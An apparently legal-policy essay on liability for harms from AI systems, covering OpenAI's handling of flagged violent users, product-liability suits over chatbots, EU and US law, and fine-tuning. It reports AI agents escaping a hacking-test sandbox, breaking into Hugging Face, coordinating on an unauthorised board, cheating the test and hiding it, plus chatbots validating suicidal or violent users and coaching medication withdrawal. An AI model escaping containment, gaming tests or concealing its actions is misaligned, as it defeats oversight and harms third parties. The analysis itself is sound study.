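If OpenAI's investigators had good reason to think Van Rootselaar might shoot people, they would have had the same reason to call the police even if ChatGPT had given her only the number of a crisis line. But few people would blame the company much if a user with no apparent bad intentions asked ChatGPT how a common rifle works, got an answer that any gun shop would give, and later killed someone.

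OpenAI's contribution to an attack depends partly on what ChatGPT told the user, but what the staff knew determined whether the company had a realistic chance to prevent one. Withholding facts that are easy to find elsewhere may achieve little, but hardly anyone else could have told the police what was in Van Rootselaar's conversations. Gardner's idea that we owe more attention to wrongs we are well placed to prevent therefore applies more strongly to her case than to Ikner's.

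It also seems odd that OpenAI stopped at banning her. The ban kept OpenAI from knowingly helping her further, but it did nothing to make her less dangerous. It may even have made her harder to watch, because she came back under an account that OpenAI had not connected to her. The ban looks harsh if reviewers thought she was only writing fiction, and inadequate if they thought she might be serious.

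By List's standard, OpenAI's claim that it "could not have known" about Ikner excuses it only if it lacked reasonable access to the information. Its software flagged Van Rootselaar two months after the Florida State shooting, so the company evidently had some ability to detect such conversations around then. But Ikner's most alarming reported questions came in the last hours and minutes before the shooting, so a human reviewer might not have seen them in time. Unless his earlier messages were clear enough to justify an alert, it is much harder to hold OpenAI answerable in his case than in Van Rootselaar's, because staff had eight months to consider that account.

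The released logs could change this assessment. If ChatGPT did teach Van Rootselaar how to avoid detection, its answers matter a great deal, because they helped keep OpenAI ignorant. The leaders' reason for staying silent matters too. If they honestly thought the evidence was too thin, they made a mistake of judgment. It would be far worse if they wanted to protect the company's image, as the plaintiffs allege and Kwon denies.

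### The case for not calling the police

Many users do not want OpenAI to read their conversations at all. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, by Al-Sibai, describes the angry reaction when the company disclosed that human reviewers could refer threatening chats to the police. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* quotes the policy, which allows reviewers to refer a case that poses an imminent danger to others. People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, abusive partners and novels they are writing. Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, feared that a duty to warn would drive dangerous patients away from treatment and so cause more violence. Reporting chats could have a similar effect if troubled teenagers stopped talking to a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

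The other worry is false alarms. Suppose reviewers see 2,000 accounts a year that look as bad as Van Rootselaar's did, and four of those users would go on to kill five people each. If OpenAI reports all 2,000 and the police stop half of the attacks, that saves ten lives, but it also sends the police to 1,996 people who would have hurt nobody. Many of us would accept that trade if nearly all the visits were brief and polite. It looks worse if some end in wrongful arrests, or with an officer shooting someone in a mental-health crisis.

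A fair judgment has to start from what the reviewers could see in June 2025, including how many similar accounts they were seeing. Those other accounts are easy to forget in hindsight, because we know about Van Rootselaar from the killings, and flagged users who hurt no one don't appear in lawsuits.

This is a good argument against reporting everyone the software flags. It is less convincing once about a dozen people have reviewed an account and some of them want to call the police, because the company has by then already invaded the user's privacy and done the most labor-intensive part of the work. A large number of cases need not prevent reporting either. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to America's clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Those reports are often easier to make, since software can match known images of abuse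 but can only estimate what a person intends to do. American law also requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but lets them set their own thresholds for reporting most threats of violence.

OpenAI does sometimes report such threats. According to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*, it alerted the FBI to a man who had used ChatGPT to detail violent plans against his former partner. In *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, the company said it trains ChatGPT to distinguish talk about violence from conversations that move towards threats. After Tumbler Ridge, it promised in a letter to a Canadian minister to get better at detecting banned users who return, whom it called "Repeat Policy Violators". Better detection would have addressed one of the clearest failures in that case without reporting more people to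 the police.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves and should have to report violent threats. A law could set the threshold for reporting, as California's does for therapists, so that users could know in advance what might lead to a report. Legislators would face the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as AI companies do, but would not have a brand to protect.

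## Is an AI model a product, and what would make it defective?

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is not a product could decide a large part of the Florida State University cases. A plaintiff suing for negligence has to show that the company was careless. Under product-liability law, she can instead show that its product was defective, and for some defects the company has to pay however careful it was. If ChatGPT is only a service, she normally can't use product-liability law.

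### From a broken wheel to a bad design

Until cars became common, American courts largely followed the old English rule that only people who had a contract with a manufacturer could sue it. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court ruled that the company owed him a duty of care anyway. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees this as part of a pattern in which the law changes when a new technology exposes people to new dangers.

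Mass production brought the next change. If a bottle of Coca-Cola explodes because of a hairline crack, the person holding it has little hope of proving which factory worker was careless. Judges and scholars argued that the maker should pay without proof of carelessness, because it was best placed to prevent such accidents and could spread the cost through insurance or prices. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a group of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, adopted this idea in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts.

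Later plaintiffs increasingly sued over products that had been made exactly as designed. Strict liability fits these cases less well, since a designer can nearly always make a product a little safer. The Third Restatement (1998) kept strict liability for manufacturing defects but required plaintiffs who challenged a design to identify a reasonable alternative. Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted this demanding test, though most now weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some way.

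| Kind of defect | Ordinary example | Possible AI example | Can the maker escape by being careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | One bottle has a crack | A server runs a corrupted copy of a model that has lost its safety training | No |
| Design | Every car of one model has a badly placed fuel tank | A chatbot agrees with users even when they are delusional | Often |
| Warning | A label omits a drug's known side effect | A developer knows that its safeguards weaken in long conversations but doesn't tell users | Usually |

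One of the two main tests courts use for defective design is the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test is easy to apply to a kettle that explodes. It is less clear what people expect from a chatbot after thousands of messages, although nearly everyone would expect it not to encourage a child to kill himself.

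The consumer-expectations test works badly for bystanders. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser they said was used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their product-liability claim in 1998, partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the victims' expectations mattered, not the farmer's. An AI model that gives a poisoner a recipe could likewise meet its user's expectations.

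The risk-utility test is closer to the Hand formula, because jurors compare the dangers of a design with its benefits. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is fairly generous to plaintiffs. Once they show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and other disadvantages would have been.

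### Should a chatbot refuse to discuss prescriptions?

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medicine. Her parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that its GPT-4o model drew up a schedule for cutting her dose to zero over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. It had not answered the complaint in court when the article appeared.

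The family's lawyers propose an unusually specific alternative design. They argue that OpenAI could have made its ban on prescription advice as firm as its ban on reproducing copyrighted text. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the copyright ban, but the guidance against giving regulated medical advice has lower authority. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a similar allegation in another case, that OpenAI blocks users who want copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

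This comparison shows that OpenAI can build firm limits, but not that every limit is equally easy to build. Software can compare an answer with a copyrighted book, and recognising a question about a prescription also seems manageable. Blocking encouragement of self-harm without abandoning people who need help is harder, because a model has to tell a suicidal teenager from a worried friend or a novelist, and it will make mistakes.

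A limit on prescription advice would be technically easier, but it would make the model refuse many harmless requests. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Suppose 1 percent of them, or 3 million people, ask about changing a prescribed dose. That is 156 million requests a year. If the average refusal costs someone $1 in delay and inconvenience, the limit costs $156 million a year. At $9.1 million a life, the government figure that Viscusi used in discussing the Pinto, the limit would have to prevent about 17 deaths a year to justify that cost. It would also have to offset any deaths the refusals caused, for instance if someone who couldn't reach a doctor at night guessed wrongly about a missed dose.

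A narrower rule is much easier to justify. Suppose ChatGPT refused only to plan how to stop a medicine without a doctor's involvement, and that 1 in 20 of these requests asked for such a plan. The rule would then cost $7.8 million a year, so preventing one death a year would justify it. It might also have been enough to prevent the plan that Wan's parents describe. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to propose the narrowest change that would have prevented their injury.

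Judging such designs case by case could produce a hundred narrow rules that are each reasonable on their own but together leave ChatGPT unable to answer most medical questions. The people those answers would have helped won't be in court when those cases are decided.

### Mushrooms, maps and social media

Product liability traditionally covered physical objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom pickers became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court rejected their product-liability claim against the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a product, even if the paper and print are. The court distinguished earlier rulings that aeronautical charts are products, since a pilot uses a chart directly, as he would an instrument. Sharkey notes that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and it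 is hard to say whether its answer was more like the chart or the book.

Sharkey would ask whether the reasons for product liability apply to something, rather than whether it is tangible. On this approach, mass-produced software is usually a product and custom-made software is usually a service. ChatGPT starts out the same for everyone, so it counts as a product. A model fine-tuned on one law firm's documents to imitate its work looks more like a service. Sharkey gives particular weight to the risk of widespread harm. That risk seems a good reason to regulate AI, but a weaker reason to call it a product, because a national chain of clinics can also endanger many people and still provides a service.

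Courts disagree about whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In the litigation over whether social media harms young people, a federal judge in California considered the platforms' features separately in 2023 and treated some as products. That same year, a California state judge held that the platforms are not products, partly because each user's experience is different, but she let the negligence claims continue.

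The platforms also relied on Section 230, an American statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025), the state judge ruled that the companies could not be negligent for allowing particular content to appear, but that the plaintiffs' experts could testify about the platforms' design. She later sent three cases to jury trials, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of them and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The case was about the platforms' design, although the court does not regard the platforms as products.

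The first important ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product-liability claims, and treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Character.AI and Google settled this case and others in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

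The distinction between design and ideas is fairly clear for a missing age check, but much harder to apply to a chatbot's tendency to agree with people. That tendency comes from how the developer trained the model, but users encounter it only in what the model writes. Judges will probably have to decide whether a plaintiff is complaining about the general tendency or about a particular opinion.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated suits

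Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, and allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies this. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

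Misuse is a weak defence if the maker could have foreseen it. Car makers, for example, have to consider crashes even though crashing is not an intended use of a car. A company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people can expect some of them to be suicidal, so the dispute should mostly be about whether its safeguards were good enough and whether better ones would have saved Adam.

According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI also said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. This is a good defense against a charge of carelessness but a less complete one against the design claim, because a well-tested product can still have a bad design.

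OpenAI has alleged that Adam was already mentally ill, which raises the question of whether ChatGPT caused his death. Ramakrishnan thinks the evidence about causation will be unclear in many such cases, but notes that courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. If a company gave no adequate warning, for example, some courts presume that the user would have heeded one. Courts also tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

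In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other suits so one judge could manage them all. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until that judge was assigned. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that California's Judicial Council has since ordered the coordination and that the cases will be heard in San Francisco.

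The petition itself covered eight suits. Five concern deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In their memorandum, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT made users dependent through features such as a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to affirm users' emotions, and constant efforts to prolong the conversation. These features are good candidates for a design claim because OpenAI built them into a product that it offered to everyone, regardless of what ChatGPT said to any one user.

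In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Two days earlier, eight state attorneys general had each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Consumer-protection laws generally cover misleading claims about services as well as goods, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT is a product.

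### The European Union's answer

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into their national laws. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial software update can count as a new release.

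Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, not just the buyer, so a bystander should not face the problem of the Oklahoma City farmer. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable uses and any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The directive lets individuals claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they didn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as savings lost because of bad investment advice.

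The most useful provisions for victims of AI probably concern evidence. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant documents. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. In a case like Wan's, the parents would still have to show that GPT-4o's advice was a likely cause of her death, but they would not have to explain how the model produced that advice.

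A company can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. An AI developer could try to use this defence for a dangerous ability that no test could have revealed. The defence would be harder to use if the developer had described the ability in its system card.

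The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A researcher who publishes a model's weights as a hobby is therefore exempt. But if a company builds those weights into a paid product, the company is responsible for defects in them. A large company that gives its weights away because wide use helps its other businesses is a harder case, since a court might reasonably call that commercial even though nobody paid.

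The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made evidence easier to get and causation easier to prove in fault-based claims. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Anyone whose loss falls outside the Product Liability Directive, such as a business defrauded with the help of a chatbot, must therefore rely on national negligence law, which differs across the 27 member states.

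### Two American bills

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from using contracts to waive users' rights.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would apply to general-purpose AI models capable enough to cause death or serious harm if humans lost control of them. Under the bill, the developer would legally be the AI model's manufacturer and could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

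Courts would use their existing rules to decide whether a model was defective, but they would have to consider the developer's testing, security and post-release monitoring, and whether a person could have intervened in time. A shutdown button that nobody could press in time would not be enough protection. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If they couldn't produce them, a court could assume that the missing records were unfavourable.

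This would partly correct the incentive not to investigate, because a firm would risk losing a case for having no records. The bill also covers conduct that has little to do with a product's design, such as whether a firm stored its model weights securely. In practice, a trial under the bill could look a lot like a negligence trial.

### Would product liability punish imperfect safeguards?

The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, who is helping the American Law Institute write principles on AI liability, worries that the Third Restatement could punish developers for adding safeguards. Under that Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. An airbag designed to inflate when its sensors detect certain forces has no manufacturing defect if it does so and the passenger is hurt anyway. But developers tend to define an AI safeguard by its result, such as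 "filter harmful content". Every harmful answer that gets through then departs from the intended design, which would make the developer strictly liable however good the filter was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

How much the tax matters depends on how often victims win design claims against developers with no filter. Suppose a model without a filter would give 100 harmful answers, each doing $1 million of damage, and a filter would stop 95 of them. A developer that uses the filter is strictly liable for the other five and pays $5 million. A developer that leaves it out faces 100 design claims and pays less only if fewer than 5 percent succeed. If the filter stops only half the answers, the developer using it pays $50 million, so leaving it out is cheaper unless at least half the design claims succeed. The tax therefore discourages partial safeguards most, and these are often the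 only kind available for a new danger.

Geistfeld would avoid this by returning to section 402A, which he thinks was originally about products that perform worse than consumers expect. An adequately warned user knows that a filter will sometimes fail, so one failure alone would not prove a defect. This rule is sensible for warned adult users, but it protects bystanders less well because they never see the warning. Courts would also have to stop developers from excusing poor safeguards by warning about everything.

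Courts could also interpret the developer's intention more realistically. A developer that tests its filter and releases it knowing that it stops 95 percent of harmful requests never intended it to stop them all. On that reading, the remaining failures are part of the design, and jurors can consider whether the developer should have built a better filter.

### Releases that are not sales

Ramakrishnan raises a different objection, that product liability applies only when a company sells or commercially distributes something. Several of the most dangerous things a developer can do with a model involve neither a sale nor commercial distribution.

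| What the developer does | Is it a commercial distribution? |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights to promote its other products | Arguably |
| Publishes the weights with no commercial motive | Almost certainly not |
| Gives a copy to an outside tester, whose employee steals it | No |
| Stores the weights carelessly, so that an insider steals them | No |
| Uses the model inside the firm, for example as a sales agent | No |

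Negligence law can cover all of these cases, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds. Courts could instead interpret "distribution" more broadly, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would have bad side effects. Everyone in a product's supply chain is normally liable for its defects, so if publishing weights for no commercial reason counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built an unpaid app on those weights could be liable for flaws they didn't help create.

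He also thinks that talk of "design" could confuse jurors. It makes sense to call a chatbot's standing instructions part of its design, because the developer chooses them. But most of a model's behaviour comes from an automated search for good weights during training, which is more like discovery. If the developer's mistake was to test too little, asking jurors about an alternative design is an indirect way to ask about the testing. And if an employee ignored a warning that a user was planning a cyberattack, the model may have nothing wrong with it.

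A plaintiff can often bring a negligence claim as well, but it may fail if the defect claim fails. In a case about a Chevrolet Blazer, a California court held that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing the car if the design was not defective. Ramakrishnan fears that a weak design claim could defeat a good claim about monitoring or testing in the same way.

Sharkey sees the focus on the product as an advantage, because an injured person can point to what the model did without first finding out what happened inside a secretive company. She also thinks the threat of lawsuits makes companies produce information about risks. Some dangers of a medicine appear only after millions of people have taken it, and lawsuits give its maker a reason to keep looking for them. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, worries that lawsuits make companies avoid looking for risks. Both effects seem real,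 and which is stronger probably depends on whether companies are penalised for not looking, as they would be under the Future of Life Institute's bill.

Their disagreement matters little for *Raine*, in which a company supplied a chatbot to its own user, but much more for stolen weights or models used only inside a firm. Ramakrishnan accepts that some form of strict product liability might be justified for egregious behaviour, such as validating a user's obvious delusions, as long as negligence law remains available for everything else.

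Sharkey has also moved away from a single rule. In *Untangling AI Liability*, she and Abraham argue that it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, treat it all as a service or give it all immunity. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the use and the type of harm. They are also less worried than many scholars that AI's inner workings are hard to understand, because courts can judge a design or a company's conduct without knowing how a model reached its answer.

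Different rules make sense for separate uses, as with a self-driving car and a chatbot that defames someone, but they are harder to apply to one general-purpose model. Someone might ask ChatGPT about a contract, a rash and a divorce in a single conversation, and it isn't obvious which rule would govern an answer that touched on all three.

### Who is the maker after someone alters the model?

Deployers often alter the models they build on. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as training the original model. It can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and one study the paper cites found that even ordinary, harmless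 data can do this.

Both companies may then know too little to prevent an accident. The developer cannot predict every alteration, and the deployer often knows little about how the developer made the model safe. If a hospital's software company fine-tunes a model on medical records and this makes the model less likely to refuse to plan an overdose, each company can plausibly say the other was better placed to notice.

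American courts hold makers of components liable if the component itself was defective. Sharkey thinks courts may sometimes go further, and relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). The defendants had supplied equipment without asbestos, and someone else later added asbestos parts. The Supreme Court held that the defendants could still have had a duty to warn. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to act once it learns that people are fine-tuning the model on images of child abuse. The comparison is imperfect, because the Court ruled under maritime law and limited the duty to products that required the dangerous part, whereas an image generator works without illegal training data.

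Under the European directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. The AI LEAD Act would make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system. Both rules depend on what counts as substantial, and a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly affect a model's safety.

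The Future of Life Institute's bill puts more of the risk on the original developer. The developer would remain the manufacturer unless it could prove that someone else had changed the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any modification the developer should have known its release would make possible. A developer that published its model's weights would find it very hard to use this exception, because it is well known in the field that users can strip the safeguards from published weights.

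Under the bill, the developer and deployer would also be jointly and severally liable, which means a victim could collect all her damages from either. Suppose the damages are $10 million and a court finds the developer 20 percent responsible and the deployer 80 percent, but the deployer has only $1 million. The developer would have to pay the other $9 million, although its own share is $2 million. This is hard on the developer, but without the rule the victim would collect only $3 million. The bill would cancel contracts that make deployers reimburse developers for such payments.

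How the law divides responsibility can affect how careful each company is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The developer and the specialist share the revenue. In this model, a weak standard imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard would.

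Suppose that without any rule, the developer puts in seven units of safety because it expects the specialist to add only one, for a total of eight. The government then requires any product the specialist sells to have at least six. The developer can now cut its contribution to two, because the specialist must add four to sell the product legally. The final product has six units of safety instead of eight.

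Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari also found that stronger and better-placed rules can raise safety and leave both developer and deployer better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Their result comes from a theoretical model of safety standards, not from evidence about how companies respond to lawsuits. But liability could similarly reduce safety if courts treated every deployer that fine-tunes a model as its only maker. Developers would have less reason to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and deployers would have to replace those safeguards without knowing how the originals worked.

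## Who answers when a model causes harm that nobody asked for?

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's computers. Nobody had told them to, and no customer was involved.

### The intrusions of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, recounts that the agents were running with reduced safeguards when they escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. They reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test and hide what they had done. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had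 used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic said the test environments were not sealed "due to a misunderstanding". Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

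Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and money for a legal fight, and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources. Slabe points out that a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry has good commercial reasons to cooperate.

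On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says that the agents stole credentials and entered parts of Hugging Face's live systems, and that LASST had to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. That injury is much less direct than Hugging Face's, but California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue on a similar basis in 2023. OpenAI agreed that the incident was serious but called the suit "completely without merit".

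On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers, asking a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He alleged that the hack was "entirely foreseeable" and that there had been at least 80 other incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*). That reply may help OpenAI defend itself over the July hack, but it will be a poor defence for any lab whose agents do the same thing next year.

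The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions that OpenAI was testing and had not yet released, so product-liability law may not apply. LASST relies instead on California's laws against unfair business practices and unauthorised computer access.

### An accomplice to nobody

A company can be complicit only if somebody else does wrong, and at Hugging Face the only other possible wrongdoers are the agents. They chose between courses of action, but it is doubtful that they could judge those choices morally in the way Pettit requires of anyone we blame. If they could not, then OpenAI was not their accomplice, and any blame it deserves is for its own conduct.

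If a model is not a responsible agent, its developer cannot shift the blame to it. A seller of matches can point to the arsonist's free choice, but the developer is more like someone who leaves a bonfire burning in a dry field. Even if a model could be to blame, that would not make its developer innocent.

The case is different when an AI encourages a person to commit a crime. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail set out with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II after telling a chatbot on the app Replika about his plan. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a human who said those things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The chatbot cannot be an accessory under English law because it has no guilty mind. But Chail was a principal wrongdoer, so it at least makes sense to ask whether Replika's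 maker was complicit in his crime.

Krook is more worried about crimes in which no human has a guilty mind. AI agents can already hire people for errands through online platforms. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a rare machine part cheaply. The agent pays a courier to collect one from a warehouse and falsely tells him that the user has bought it. If a human had tricked the courier, the law would treat that human as the thief. But here the courier believed he was making an ordinary delivery and the user asked for nothing illegal, so no human counts as the thief.

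### Does autonomy leave a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. In Krook's summary, Matthias starts from the traditional idea that manufacturers can fairly be held responsible for faults in their products because they control how those products behave. A machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer cannot predict, so the manufacturer lacks that control. The user cannot predict the machine's behaviour either, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

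The weak point in this argument is its account of what the manufacturer has to predict. A developer usually can't predict which conversation or task will go wrong, but it may know quite well what kind of thing will go wrong and how often. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of its users in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. OpenAI can plan for these users even though it could not have identified any of them in advance.

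Hilbert also argues that human intentions shape every stage of an AI system. People choose the goal that training rewards, the training data, the setting in which the model works, its instructions and how closely to monitor it afterwards. He thinks courts can trace these decisions and give each person a share of responsibility according to how specific their intentions were and how much they could foresee.

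From this we know whom to question, but not whether any of them is to blame. A manager who tells a salesman to increase revenue doesn't intend the fraud that the salesman commits to get it. Hilbert accepts that hardly anyone intends the harmful result, and that unpredictable behaviour reduces responsibility. In the hard cases, blame therefore depends on whether people at the company could have foreseen the danger and prevented it.

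OpenAI had a good deal of control, since it decided how many agents to run, which safeguards to switch off and how to contain the test. Reducing the safeguards had a legitimate purpose, because a hacking test is of little use if the model refuses to hack. But it also made containment much more important. LASST alleges that OpenAI gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended, which would have given them a reason to look for another way. I think the strongest criticism of OpenAI is that it ran a hacking test without making sure the agents couldn't get out.

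It is less clear what OpenAI knew beforehand. Delangue said the attack was possibly the first of its kind. Anthropic's intrusions had started earlier, but nobody had noticed them. Anthropic later found them by checking its own records, so by List's standard of reasonable access to information, it could have known about the first one months before it did.

There can still be a gap in responsibility. A developer might test carefully, contain its agents well and watch them closely, yet one of them might do damage in a way that no expert had imagined. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame, as in List's example of the accidental stampede. The developer could still owe compensation, and it could not call the same kind of damage unforeseeable if it happened again.

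### Treating the model as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer normally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. If a shop's delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim from the shop without showing that the shop did anything wrong. If the rule applied to AI, a company would have to pay for its AI agents' wrongs, so Hugging Face would not have to prove what careful testing looks like.

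The first difficulty is that a model, unlike the driver, can't commit a legal wrong. A court would have to ask whether the model's conduct would have been wrong if a person had done it. That is easy to answer for a break-in but harder for a mistake. Suppose a model misreads one scan in every 1,000, while careful doctors misread five. If any doctor would have read that one scan correctly, a court that compares the model with a doctor on that scan alone will call the model careless and hold the hospital liable, even though the model makes fewer mistakes overall.

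It is also hard to decide who the employer is. Hilbert thinks the comparison works well for a deployer that puts an agent to work, but he finds it unclear how far it covers the developer that trained the model. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a case about software that screens job applicants, the judge only allowed the claim to continue, and the possible agent was Workday, not its software. Hilbert wrongly says that the court held a company liable on a basis like the employer comparison.

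Employers also tend to escape liability when an employee was pursuing his own purposes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI could say that it never wanted them to attack anyone, but they look more like an employee who breaks the rules to meet a target than one who commits a crime for his own ends.

### Letting the victim reach a jury

Ramakrishnan prefers to extend negligence law. Today, a judge can end a negligence case before trial if the victim has no evidence of what the defendant did carelessly. Product-liability law already relaxes this requirement for obvious malfunctions. If the brakes on a new car fail on the drive home, a jury may infer a defect even if nobody can identify the faulty part.

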